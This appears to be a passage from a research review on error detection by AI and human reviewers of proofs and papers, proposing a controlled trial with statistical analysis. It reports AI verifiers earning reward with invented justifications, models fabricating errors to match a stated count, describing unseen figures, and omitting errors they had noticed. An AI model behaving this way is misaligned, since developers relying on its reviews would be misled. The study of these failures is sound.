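Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that training can encourage this fault, and changed the training to discourage it. They were building a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists any issues and gives a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians had already scored a sample of proofs in the same way. At first, the reward for each review was

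reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|),

where "format" is 1 if the review has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This formula doesn't consider whether the listed issues exist. If the experts gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by also giving it 0 and inventing a reason. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's reviews. A review received 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the issues were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to give these grades, and its grade became a third factor:

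reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|) × meta-verifier's grade.

R1's proof with the reversed inequality illustrates the difference. Suppose that the experts scored it 0 and that the meta-verifier grades correctly.

| Proof and review | Verifier's score | First reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's proof: the review identifies the invalid last step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R1's proof: the review faults the valid opening step instead | 0 | 1 | 0 |
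| R1's proof: the review reports no issues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A sound proof: the review faults a valid step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the second row changes. The first formula already penalised invented errors in sound proofs, because they led to the wrong score. The new factor mainly removes the reward for marking down a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Consistent with this, the average grade of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores became no more accurate. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier had been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier, which also supplied these grades.

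Shao and colleagues later used the same check to label new proofs without experts. The verifier reviewed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked each review that reported an issue several times. If a majority vote upheld enough of the harshest reviews, the proof received their score. If no reported issue was upheld in any review, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

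The procedure relies on the assumption that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Suppose that a single review finds the error in 40% of flawed proofs and invents one in 10% of sound proofs. If eight independent reviews examine each proof and one report is enough to fault it, they will fault 98% of flawed proofs but also 57% of sound ones. If a check then upholds 90% of real errors and 10% of invented ones, the procedure will still fault about 97% of flawed proofs but only 8% of sound ones. The actual gain would be smaller because repeated reviews by one model are not independent, since the model may repeat the same mistake.

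The verifier's instructions also require it to discuss steps it doubted and, where a step turns out to be correct, to explain why it had doubts and why the step is right. This lets a reviewer investigate a weak suspicion without having to report it as an error. Shao and colleagues did not test this requirement separately.

### Asking a model to review or to check

Researchers have tested general instructions against error-finding ones more directly on AI reviewers than on human experts. Liu and Shah (2023) ran an early test using GPT-4 in *ReviewerGPT?*. They invented a short paper which claimed that searching a sorted list of *m* numbers takes at least √*m* comparisons. The standard method, binary search, needs only about log₂ *m*, which for a million numbers is about 20 comparisons instead of 1,000.

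When Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 to write a review, it praised the result as a possible advance and recommended conditional acceptance. The review mentioned that binary search takes time proportional to log *m* but did not point out the contradiction. When they asked GPT-4 to check whether the claims were correct, it identified the error. The model had the relevant information both times but applied it only when asked to check the claims, much as people who know the story of Noah still accept a question that names Moses instead.

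*FLAWS* (2025), a test of error detection in scientific papers, cites this comparison as the reason for asking models to identify errors instead of writing a general review. But the comparison was an informal pilot with one invented paper. In their main experiment, Liu and Shah used only error-finding prompts, on 13 short papers that each contained an error. GPT-4 found the error in seven of the papers in at least one of nine attempts, and faulted a correct claim in two of the papers.

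Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, ran a larger comparison using 55 machine-learning papers with 145 planted errors. Two open models reviewed each paper twice, once with an ordinary review prompt and once with a prompt that also told them to check numbers in the abstract against the results, and claims about figures against the figures. Detection rose from 12.1% with the first prompt to 22.2% with the second. Alharbi did not use the second prompt on unaltered papers, so the change in false alarms is unknown. On the equal-variance model, a lower criterion for reporting errors would by itself explain the gain if the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to about 11%.

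The models' overall scores were of little use in the same study. Human reviewers' average scores for the papers ranged from 3.4 to 6.8, while the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1. In half of the reviews based on text alone, the models also described figures they had not received.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. The team planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had AI models review both the altered papers and clean copies. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other gave 978 lines of instructions on checking the mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. Three models received both prompts, as did Claude Code, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 that can run programs and fetch papers.

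| Planted errors detected | Astrophysics: short prompt | Astrophysics: checking prompt | Machine learning: short prompt | Machine learning: checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The checking prompt helped most where detection with the short prompt was low. The systems ranked nearly the same on subtle, clear and blatant errors, so the gains were not limited to easy cases. The long list of instructions was not essential. With a concise version of the checking prompt, GPT-5.5 detected 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. Braz and colleagues similarly found that a checklist added little to a short security brief.

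The results for false reports were mixed. Zubeldia and colleagues measured what share of a model's error reports on clean papers were clearly false, not the false-alarm rate. In astrophysics, the checking prompt lowered this share for GPT-5.5 (from 8.7% to 3.4%) and raised it for Claude Opus 4.7 (from 1.0% to 5.2%). In machine learning, it raised the share for all three models. For Claude Code, it lowered the share in both fields.

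The share of reports that are false can rise even when a reviewer improves. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 12 false reports out of 131 with the short prompt and 9 out of 69 with the checking prompt. The share rose from 9% to 13%, but the number of false reports fell and detection of planted errors rose by 17 percentage points. GPT-5.5 seems to have been better at telling real errors from false ones with the checking prompt, although the numbers of false reports are small and other AI systems decided most of the cases. A person checked the results for only one paper, and only for the planted errors.

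False reports were concentrated in mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical errors reported in clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers were clearly false. The figure for general issues, such as contradictions between sections, was 3%. A developer who asks an AI critic to find errors in proofs should therefore expect many of its reports to be wrong.

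The checking prompt worked partly by getting Claude Code to check calculations with code. On the astrophysics papers, the agent wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs for this with the checking prompt and none with the short one, though it had the same tools both times. It never fetched a cited paper with either prompt. Skepthical, a system by the same researchers that has to retrieve the cited papers, detected 47% of citation errors in astrophysics, compared with Claude Code's 27%. Some of this difference may come from Skepthical's use of models from three companies.

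An AI reviewer may notice an error but leave it out of its final review. *ProReviewer*, a system that keeps a log while it investigates a paper, detected 27% of the errors in 115 papers with one planted error each. According to *ProReviewer* (2026), some of the missed errors appeared in the log but not in the review. Similarly, some translators lowered a score without marking the error they had noticed.

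### Stating how many errors to find

A reviewer's instructions can also state or imply how many errors there are. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* describes ErrorBench, a test in which six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English, each containing three to seven errors. One prompt asked whether there were any errors, another stated that there were, and three others gave an exact number that was correct, two too high or two too low.

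Telling the models only that errors existed had little effect on how many they reported. The average changed by less than one error for every model, and the change was statistically reliable for only two. But all the passages did contain errors, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the statement were false. Such a prompt might have more effect on a model that finds nothing in a sound passage, because it has no real errors to report.

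Stating a number had a much larger effect on four of the models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The high number was always four more than the low one, and these models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the high number, or 82–94% of the difference. The error counts from two Gemini models changed by only about 0.1 to 0.2, but these models reported too few errors under every prompt, so they were not necessarily more accurate.

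In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first reported only that "theirselves" should be "themselves", which was correct. When told that the passage contained six errors, it reported six by repeating that correction and adding five false ones, four about spaces before punctuation marks and one about a missing article before "depression". It still missed the other three real errors. A developer who looked only at the totals would see the model go from reporting three too few errors to two too many, and might not realise that it had found no new ones.

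A low number had the opposite effect. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors when given no number and two when told there were two. All six models did best when the stated number was too low, as measured by a score that gives more weight to avoiding false corrections than to finding every error. They apparently kept some of their better-founded reports and dropped many of the doubtful ones, as a reviewer with a higher criterion would.

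Even telling the models the correct number of errors mostly improved their counts, not their corrections. In a follow-up with 83 passages, the models also rewrote the text. Stating the true number raised a score for agreement on the count by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a score for the corrections by only 0.04.

Limits on the number of reports might have a similar effect. *FLAWS* caps the number and length of the passages a model may quote as erroneous, so that a model can't succeed by quoting most of the paper. It also asks for the most significant errors first. The cap is sensible, but a model might quote as many passages as it allows, even if fewer contain errors. Testing models on clean papers could show whether this happens.

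### What carries over to human experts

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to human experts. Even among AI reviewers it varied widely, with the same change of prompt raising detection by 1 to 40 percentage points depending on the model and the field. Human experts also differ from models in how literally they follow instructions. A mathematician told to expect six errors might stop looking after the sixth, or lower the standard for what counts as an error, but would be less likely than a model to invent errors to reach the total. Milder versions of the problem do occur in people. After Braz and colleagues told developers about a vulnerability, some mistook an ordinary bug for it, and radiologists' reports changed with what they had reason to expect.

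The way a checking prompt helps is more likely to apply to people. Claude Code ran calculations only when its instructions called for them, and GPT-4 used its knowledge of binary search only when asked to check the claims. An expert may likewise know how to test a doubtful step but not bother when the brief asks only for an overall opinion. Claude Code's failure to fetch the cited papers suggests that a developer who needs a particular check should require evidence that the reviewer did it.

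Searching for errors and confirming them in separate steps should also work with people, who already do this when a second expert examines a reported flaw. The benefit depends on how well the second expert rejects false reports, and the translators Riley and colleagues tested varied widely in this ability. The developer would also have to pay for each additional human review, whereas DeepSeek could run its verifier 64 times on the same proof.

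In OpenAI's experiment, contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Experts who treat an AI critic's list as the whole task may check its entries carefully but overlook errors the critic missed. Asking them to record their own findings before they see the list would reduce this risk, though the critic would then save less time.

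## Design of a direct experiment

A trial could randomly assign expert reviewers either to find errors or to judge overall quality, then count both the real errors they found and their false alarms. People with olympiad or university training in mathematics could review proofs that language models have written for competition problems. The same design would work for code.

### Pairs of nearly identical proofs

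The trial needs about 60 pairs of proofs, each consisting of a sound proof and a copy with one planted error. Each reviewer sees only one version from each pair, chosen at random, as Kamas and colleagues randomly assigned students the sound or distorted version of a question. The two versions share their topic, length and style, so only the error can explain why reviewers fault one more often than the other.

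Each reviewer receives 30 proofs from 30 different pairs, 10 flawed and 20 sound, in random order. The designers rotate the versions so that, under each brief, a third of the reviewers who see a proof from a given pair see the flawed one.

Planted errors should resemble the mistakes that models make. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of computer-checkable proofs, includes errors planted in two ways. In the first, an AI model changes a single point in a correct proof so that the proof fails. The second plants mistakes that theorem-proving models commonly make, identified by studying their failed proofs. The second method suits this trial better because developers want experts to catch a model's own errors.

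A program can confirm that the twins differ only where they should. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes an edit that changed a 40 to a 43, with a check that every other character in the proof stayed the same. For human reviewers, however, a change in one place may be too easy to spot. If the next line still uses 40, they will notice the mismatch or dismiss it as a typing error. The error should therefore carry through the later lines, as a real mistake would, and the designers should check that nothing else has changed.

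Some edits meant to introduce an error leave the argument valid. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) lists replacing "closed interval" with "open interval" among its changes, which can have this result, and warns that its data may be noisy. Specialists therefore need to confirm that the argument in each edited version actually fails.

Designers could also start from a real error and repair it. Li and colleagues gave a model a summary of each of the 26 confirmed errors in its Euclid proofs, and it then proved all 26 propositions correctly. But a new proof may differ from the old one throughout, so a twin requires a small repair. This isn't always possible. For example, R1's proof could not be used because no small edit would correct it.

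### Certifying the sound twins

A reviewer's approval is not enough to establish that a control output has no errors. In a check reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), an AI judge scored the severity of problems in 13 proofs that reviewers had described as correct. Two of the 13 scored at least 5 out of 10, as did 12 of 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw. The judge may have been wrong about those two, but someone would have to recheck them to find out.

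Certification could have three stages. First, AI critics search each candidate several times, and experts examine every problem they report, as Li and colleagues did. Neither the critics nor the experts should treat an argument as flawed because it is shorter. The three false reports in that study arose because the AI judge compared the proofs with a longer published version and treated an omitted case as an error. Second, three specialists who are not in the trial read each proof without a time limit, and the designers keep only the proofs that all three accept. Third, a few pilot reviewers work through the material. Braz and colleagues ran 13 pilot sessions, partly to find and remove defects they had not planted.

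Requiring referees to agree quickly reduces the amount of usable material. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, started with 39 AI solutions to research problems, dropped those from one error-prone system, and kept only those on which the referees agreed. Sixteen remained, of which three were correct. Proofs on which referees agree may also be unusually clear, in which case the trial would underestimate false alarms on ordinary work.

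### Grading subtlety

Before the trial, the designers should grade each error by how hard it is to find, because grading it by how many trial reviewers miss it would be circular. A separate group of about a dozen experts could review the flawed version in each pair. The share who find each error would determine whether it is classed as obvious, moderate or subtle, with 20 pairs in each class.

The type of error can also indicate how hard it is to find. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models diagnosed steps that cited an inapplicable rule more easily than steps that applied the right rule but got the wrong result. To catch the second kind, a reader has to work out the correct result and compare it with the one given, so human experts may well find it harder too.

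Every planted error, however subtle, should invalidate its proof, so that reviewers who do not report it cannot reasonably say that they noticed it but thought it unimportant.

### The two briefs

Both groups read the same opening:

> You will review 30 proofs written by AI models. About one third of them contain a flaw. A flaw is an error or gap that makes the argument fail and that a competent reader could not repair in a line or two. Typing errors, style and routine steps left to the reader do not count as flaws. You have up to 20 minutes for each proof. You may use pen, paper and a calculator, but not AI tools or web searches. Your pay does not depend on your answers.

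The holistic brief continues:

> Read the proof and judge it as a whole. Decide whether, taken overall, it is acceptable as a complete solution.

The flaw-seeking brief continues:

> Search the proof for flaws. Go through it step by step and try to find any place where the argument fails.

Both briefs end in the same way:

> Then answer three questions. (1) Is the proof acceptable or flawed? (2) How sure are you, from 1 (guessing) to 5 (certain)? (3) If you answered "flawed", quote the passage with the most serious flaw and explain in one or two sentences what is wrong.

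Reviewers in both conditions get the same definition of a flaw, which keeps the threshold the same. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a standard and a strict instruction for AI graders, and both ask the grader to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". But the strict one also says that every non-trivial claim needs justification, so it changes what counts as a flaw as well as how the grader searches.

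The third question is needed to determine whether a reviewer found the planted error, but it also gives reviewers with the holistic brief a reason to look for errors. The trial will therefore probably underestimate the difference between a flaw-seeking brief and a purely holistic one.

The designers assign reviewers to briefs at random, balancing the groups for experience. Each reviewer gets only one brief, because someone who has spent hours searching for errors may find it hard to go back to judging overall quality. The software records how long each reviewer spends on each proof.

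### Crediting hits and handling unplanned flaws

A reviewer scores a hit only by identifying the planted error. One of the test sets by Barkallah and colleagues records only where each error is, such as "Lemma 5". Another also records what is wrong, so a checker has to give the right reason, and the trial should use this stricter standard. Two coders who do not know which brief a reviewer received compare each explanation with a description of the error written in advance. A reviewer who quotes a later line still gets the hit if they trace the problem back to the planted error, but a reviewer who faults a valid step in a flawed proof does not.

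A second count should include every "flawed" verdict on a flawed proof, whatever reason the reviewer gives. If a brief raises this count but not the stricter count, the extra verdicts were correct only by luck.

Some reviewers will find real flaws that the designers did not plant. Barkallah and colleagues had a similar problem with 100 research papers whose authors had disclosed particular errors. A checker might report real errors that the authors had not disclosed, so the count of false reports was only an upper limit on the true number.

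A panel of three specialists should therefore examine every complaint that does not match a planted error, without knowing which instructions the reviewer received. One specialist's judgment would not be reliable enough. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms of scientific papers. Two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement because most criticisms were correct.

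If the panel confirms an unplanned flaw in a supposedly sound proof, the designers should remove that pair from the main analysis for every reviewer. Rescoring false alarms as hits only for reviewers who reported the flaw would favour whichever group reports more. A secondary analysis can treat the proof as flawed for everyone, so that reviewers who accepted it count as having missed the flaw. The panel should also count complaints that are correct but too minor to meet the definition, since a difference between the groups would suggest that the briefs had changed the threshold after all.

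### How many reviewers

Suppose the briefs produce the rates in the earlier worked example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgements. For hit rates of 50% and 69%, *n* is 101 judgements of flawed proofs. For false-alarm rates of 6.7% and 15.9%, it is 182 judgements of sound ones.

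Some reviewers are stricter than others, so judgements by the same person are not independent. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from these stable differences between reviewers. If it is 0.1 and each reviewer judges *m* proofs of one kind, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.1. This factor is 1.9 for 10 flawed proofs and 2.9 for 20 sound ones, so the trial needs 20 reviewers per group to compare hit rates and 27 to compare false-alarm rates.

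A change in discrimination is harder to detect, because d′ combines the random error in both rates. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give the standard approximation for its variance:

var(d′) ≈ *H*(1 − *H*) / [*N*_f × φ(*z*(*H*))²] + *F*(1 − *F*) / [*N*_s × φ(*z*(*F*))²]

Here *N*_f and *N*_s are the numbers of judgements of flawed and sound proofs, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the given point. The curve is low in its tails, so the same error changes *z* more when the false-alarm rate is small. An error of one percentage point changes *z* by about 0.025 near a rate of 50%, but by about 0.077 near 7%.

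| Difference to detect | Independent judgements per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, 50% against 69% | 101 flawed | 20 |
| False-alarm rate, 6.7% against 15.9% | 182 sound | 27 |
| d′, 1.5 against 2.0 | 220 flawed and 440 sound | 54 |

With only 27 reviewers per group, the trial could reliably detect only changes in d′ of about 0.7 or more. It might then show that hits and false alarms had both risen without showing whether discrimination had changed.

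The figure of 54 assumes that reviewers' hit rates and false-alarm rates vary independently. Fewer reviewers would be enough if they differ mainly in their criterion, because the two rates then rise and fall together and much of the variation cancels out in d′. The trial would need more reviewers if they differ mainly in discrimination. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that a brief helps with some errors and not others. A pilot and a simulation based on its results would give a better estimate.

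At 20 minutes per proof, 108 reviewers would need up to 1,080 hours. That is a lot of time but realistic, since grading for *QEDBENCH* also took more than 1,000 hours.

### Analysing the verdicts

Calculating d′ for each reviewer and comparing the averages works badly with so few proofs per person. A reviewer whose true false-alarm rate is 6.7% has a 25% chance of raising no false alarms on 20 sound proofs, and d′ is then undefined without an arbitrary adjustment. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, shows that the usual adjustments give biased averages in small samples, and recommends 50 to 100 trials per condition when d′ is below 3. In one set of simulations, all participants had the same true d′, but half had 20 trials of each kind and half had 80. The group with fewer trials appeared significantly better in 8.8% of the simulated experiments, instead of the expected 2.5%.

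A mixed-effects probit model avoids this by analysing all the individual verdicts together. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to use such a model for judgements of lies. Adapted to this trial, it is

probability of reporting the flaw = Φ(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × flawed + *b*₂ × brief + *b*₃ × flawed × brief + reviewer effects + pair effects).

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. "Flawed" is ½ for a flawed proof and −½ for a sound one, and "brief" is 1 for flaw-seeking and 0 for holistic. For sound proofs, the outcome is any report of a flaw. The coefficients then correspond to the measures of signal detection theory:

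- *b*₀ is −c under the holistic brief.
- *b*₁ is d′ under the holistic brief.
- *b*₂ is the fall in c under the flaw-seeking brief.
- *b*₃ is the rise in d′ under the flaw-seeking brief.

In the worked example, a lower criterion alone would give *b*₂ = 0.5 and *b*₃ = 0. Better discrimination with the same false-alarm rate would give *b*₂ = 0.25 and *b*₃ = 0.5.

The reviewer effects let criterion and discrimination vary from person to person. The pair effects let some proofs look more suspicious than others and some errors be easier to find. Leaving out these differences can make results look more certain than they are. Zloteanu and Vuorre's example has 4,240 judgements by 106 people, but the 95% interval for d′ still runs from −0.35 to 0.38. Each video in that example was either true or false, whereas twins present the same proof with and without an error, so the trial can separate how suspicious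 a proof looks from how easy its error is to notice.

| Flaw-seeking brief compared with holistic | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More hits, no more false alarms, higher d′ | Better discrimination |
| More hits and more false alarms, same d′ | Lower criterion only |
| More hits and more false alarms, higher d′ | Better discrimination, with more false alarms as a cost |
| Same hits, more false alarms, lower d′ | The brief creates doubts but finds no more errors |
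| No clear difference in either rate | No large effect, if the intervals are narrow |

If detection improves more for subtle errors than for obvious ones, that would not by itself show that reviewers discriminate better. The confidence ratings can show whether bell curves of unequal width have distorted d′.

The experiment also needs a definition of "same d′". Zloteanu and Vuorre suggest deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter, and use 0.1 in either direction as an illustration. Even with 54 reviewers per group, the 95% interval for the change in d′ would extend about 0.35 on each side of the estimate, so the trial could rule out a large change but could not show that d′ had stayed practically the same.

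If reviewers asked to find errors take longer than those asked to judge overall quality, the extra time is part of the instruction's effect, and simply adjusting for it in the statistical model could hide how the instruction works. A later trial that gives both groups the same fixed reading time would show whether any advantage remains.

### Other briefs worth testing

A targeted brief could tell reviewers to check the direction of every inequality and the conditions of every theorem. About half of the planted errors should be of these two kinds and the rest of other kinds, so that the trial can detect whether reviewers neglect errors the brief doesn't mention. Each half would contain fewer judgements than the full set, so comparing the halves would require more reviewers.

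Another brief could ask for a list of errors followed by an overall verdict. Reviewers could then record a small doubt without having to reject the proof. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study followed a similar order, judging each criticism before comparing whole reviews. The trial would score the list and the verdict separately, because an expert may list a real error and still accept the proof.

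The last candidate is a rule that reviewers must support every reported flaw with evidence, such as a counterexample or a corrected calculation. For R1's proof, three numbers that bring its lower bound below 2 would be enough. The rule should discourage vague complaints, but it may also suppress correct doubts that a reviewer can't prove in time. Evidence also doesn't guarantee that a criticism is correct. Kim and colleagues required AI reviewers to support each criticism with quotations and comments, and the scientists still judged between 14% and 18% of the criticisms incorrect or unclear.

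Testing all of these at once would take about 380 reviewers, with 76 per group instead of 54, because comparing four briefs with the holistic one requires a stricter significance level to limit chance findings. It would make more sense to run the two-group trial first and add the other briefs if it shows an effect worth improving.

### Correcting an apparent error rate

The measured rates would also be useful after the trial. If a developer knows how often experts report flawed and sound outputs, the equation for the apparent error rate can be solved for the true prevalence:

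prevalence = (apparent error rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978. Suppose that experts told to look for flaws have a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and report 220 of 1,000 new proofs as flawed. The estimated prevalence is (0.22 − 0.16) / (0.69 − 0.16), or about 11%, which is about half the apparent rate of 22%.

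*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty in all three measured rates. If the hit and false-alarm rates come from 54 reviewers, with the same allowance for strictness as above, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 19%. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. When flaws are rare, a developer who wants a more precise estimate should therefore devote more of the experiment to sound controls than to planted errors.

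The correction can fail in several ways:

- The hit rate is close to the false-alarm rate. The estimator requires the hit rate to be higher, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, but a small gap is also a problem. With a hit rate of 30%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and an apparent rate of 22%, the estimate is 20%. If the false-alarm rate is really 18%, it becomes 33%.
- The rates come from different material. If experts catch only 45% of real errors instead of 69% of planted ones, the estimate in the main example rises from 11% to 21%.
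- The new reviewers expect a different prevalence. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the prevalence changes, provided that the judge's error rates do not. Human experts may change their criterion when they expect fewer flaws.
- The rates measure different things. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against combining the share of failure patterns that a judge detects with an apparent rate per conversational turn. Here, the apparent rate includes every "flawed" verdict, so the hit rate must include them too, even those given for the wrong reason.
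- The apparent rate is at or near zero. A reviewer who reports nothing may have seen only sound work or missed every error, and the formula cannot tell which. If the apparent rate is below the false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative.

A developer who compares two models should measure the experts' error rates on each model's outputs, because the rates may differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined AI judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 9 percentage points on the first model's answers and by 38 on the second's. In a comparison on one subject, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, and the uncertainty interval excluded the true difference.

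The correction also applies only to the total. In the example, about 142 of the 220 reported proofs would be sound, but the formula does not identify which ones, so the developer still has to check individual reports before using them as a standard for ordinary raters.
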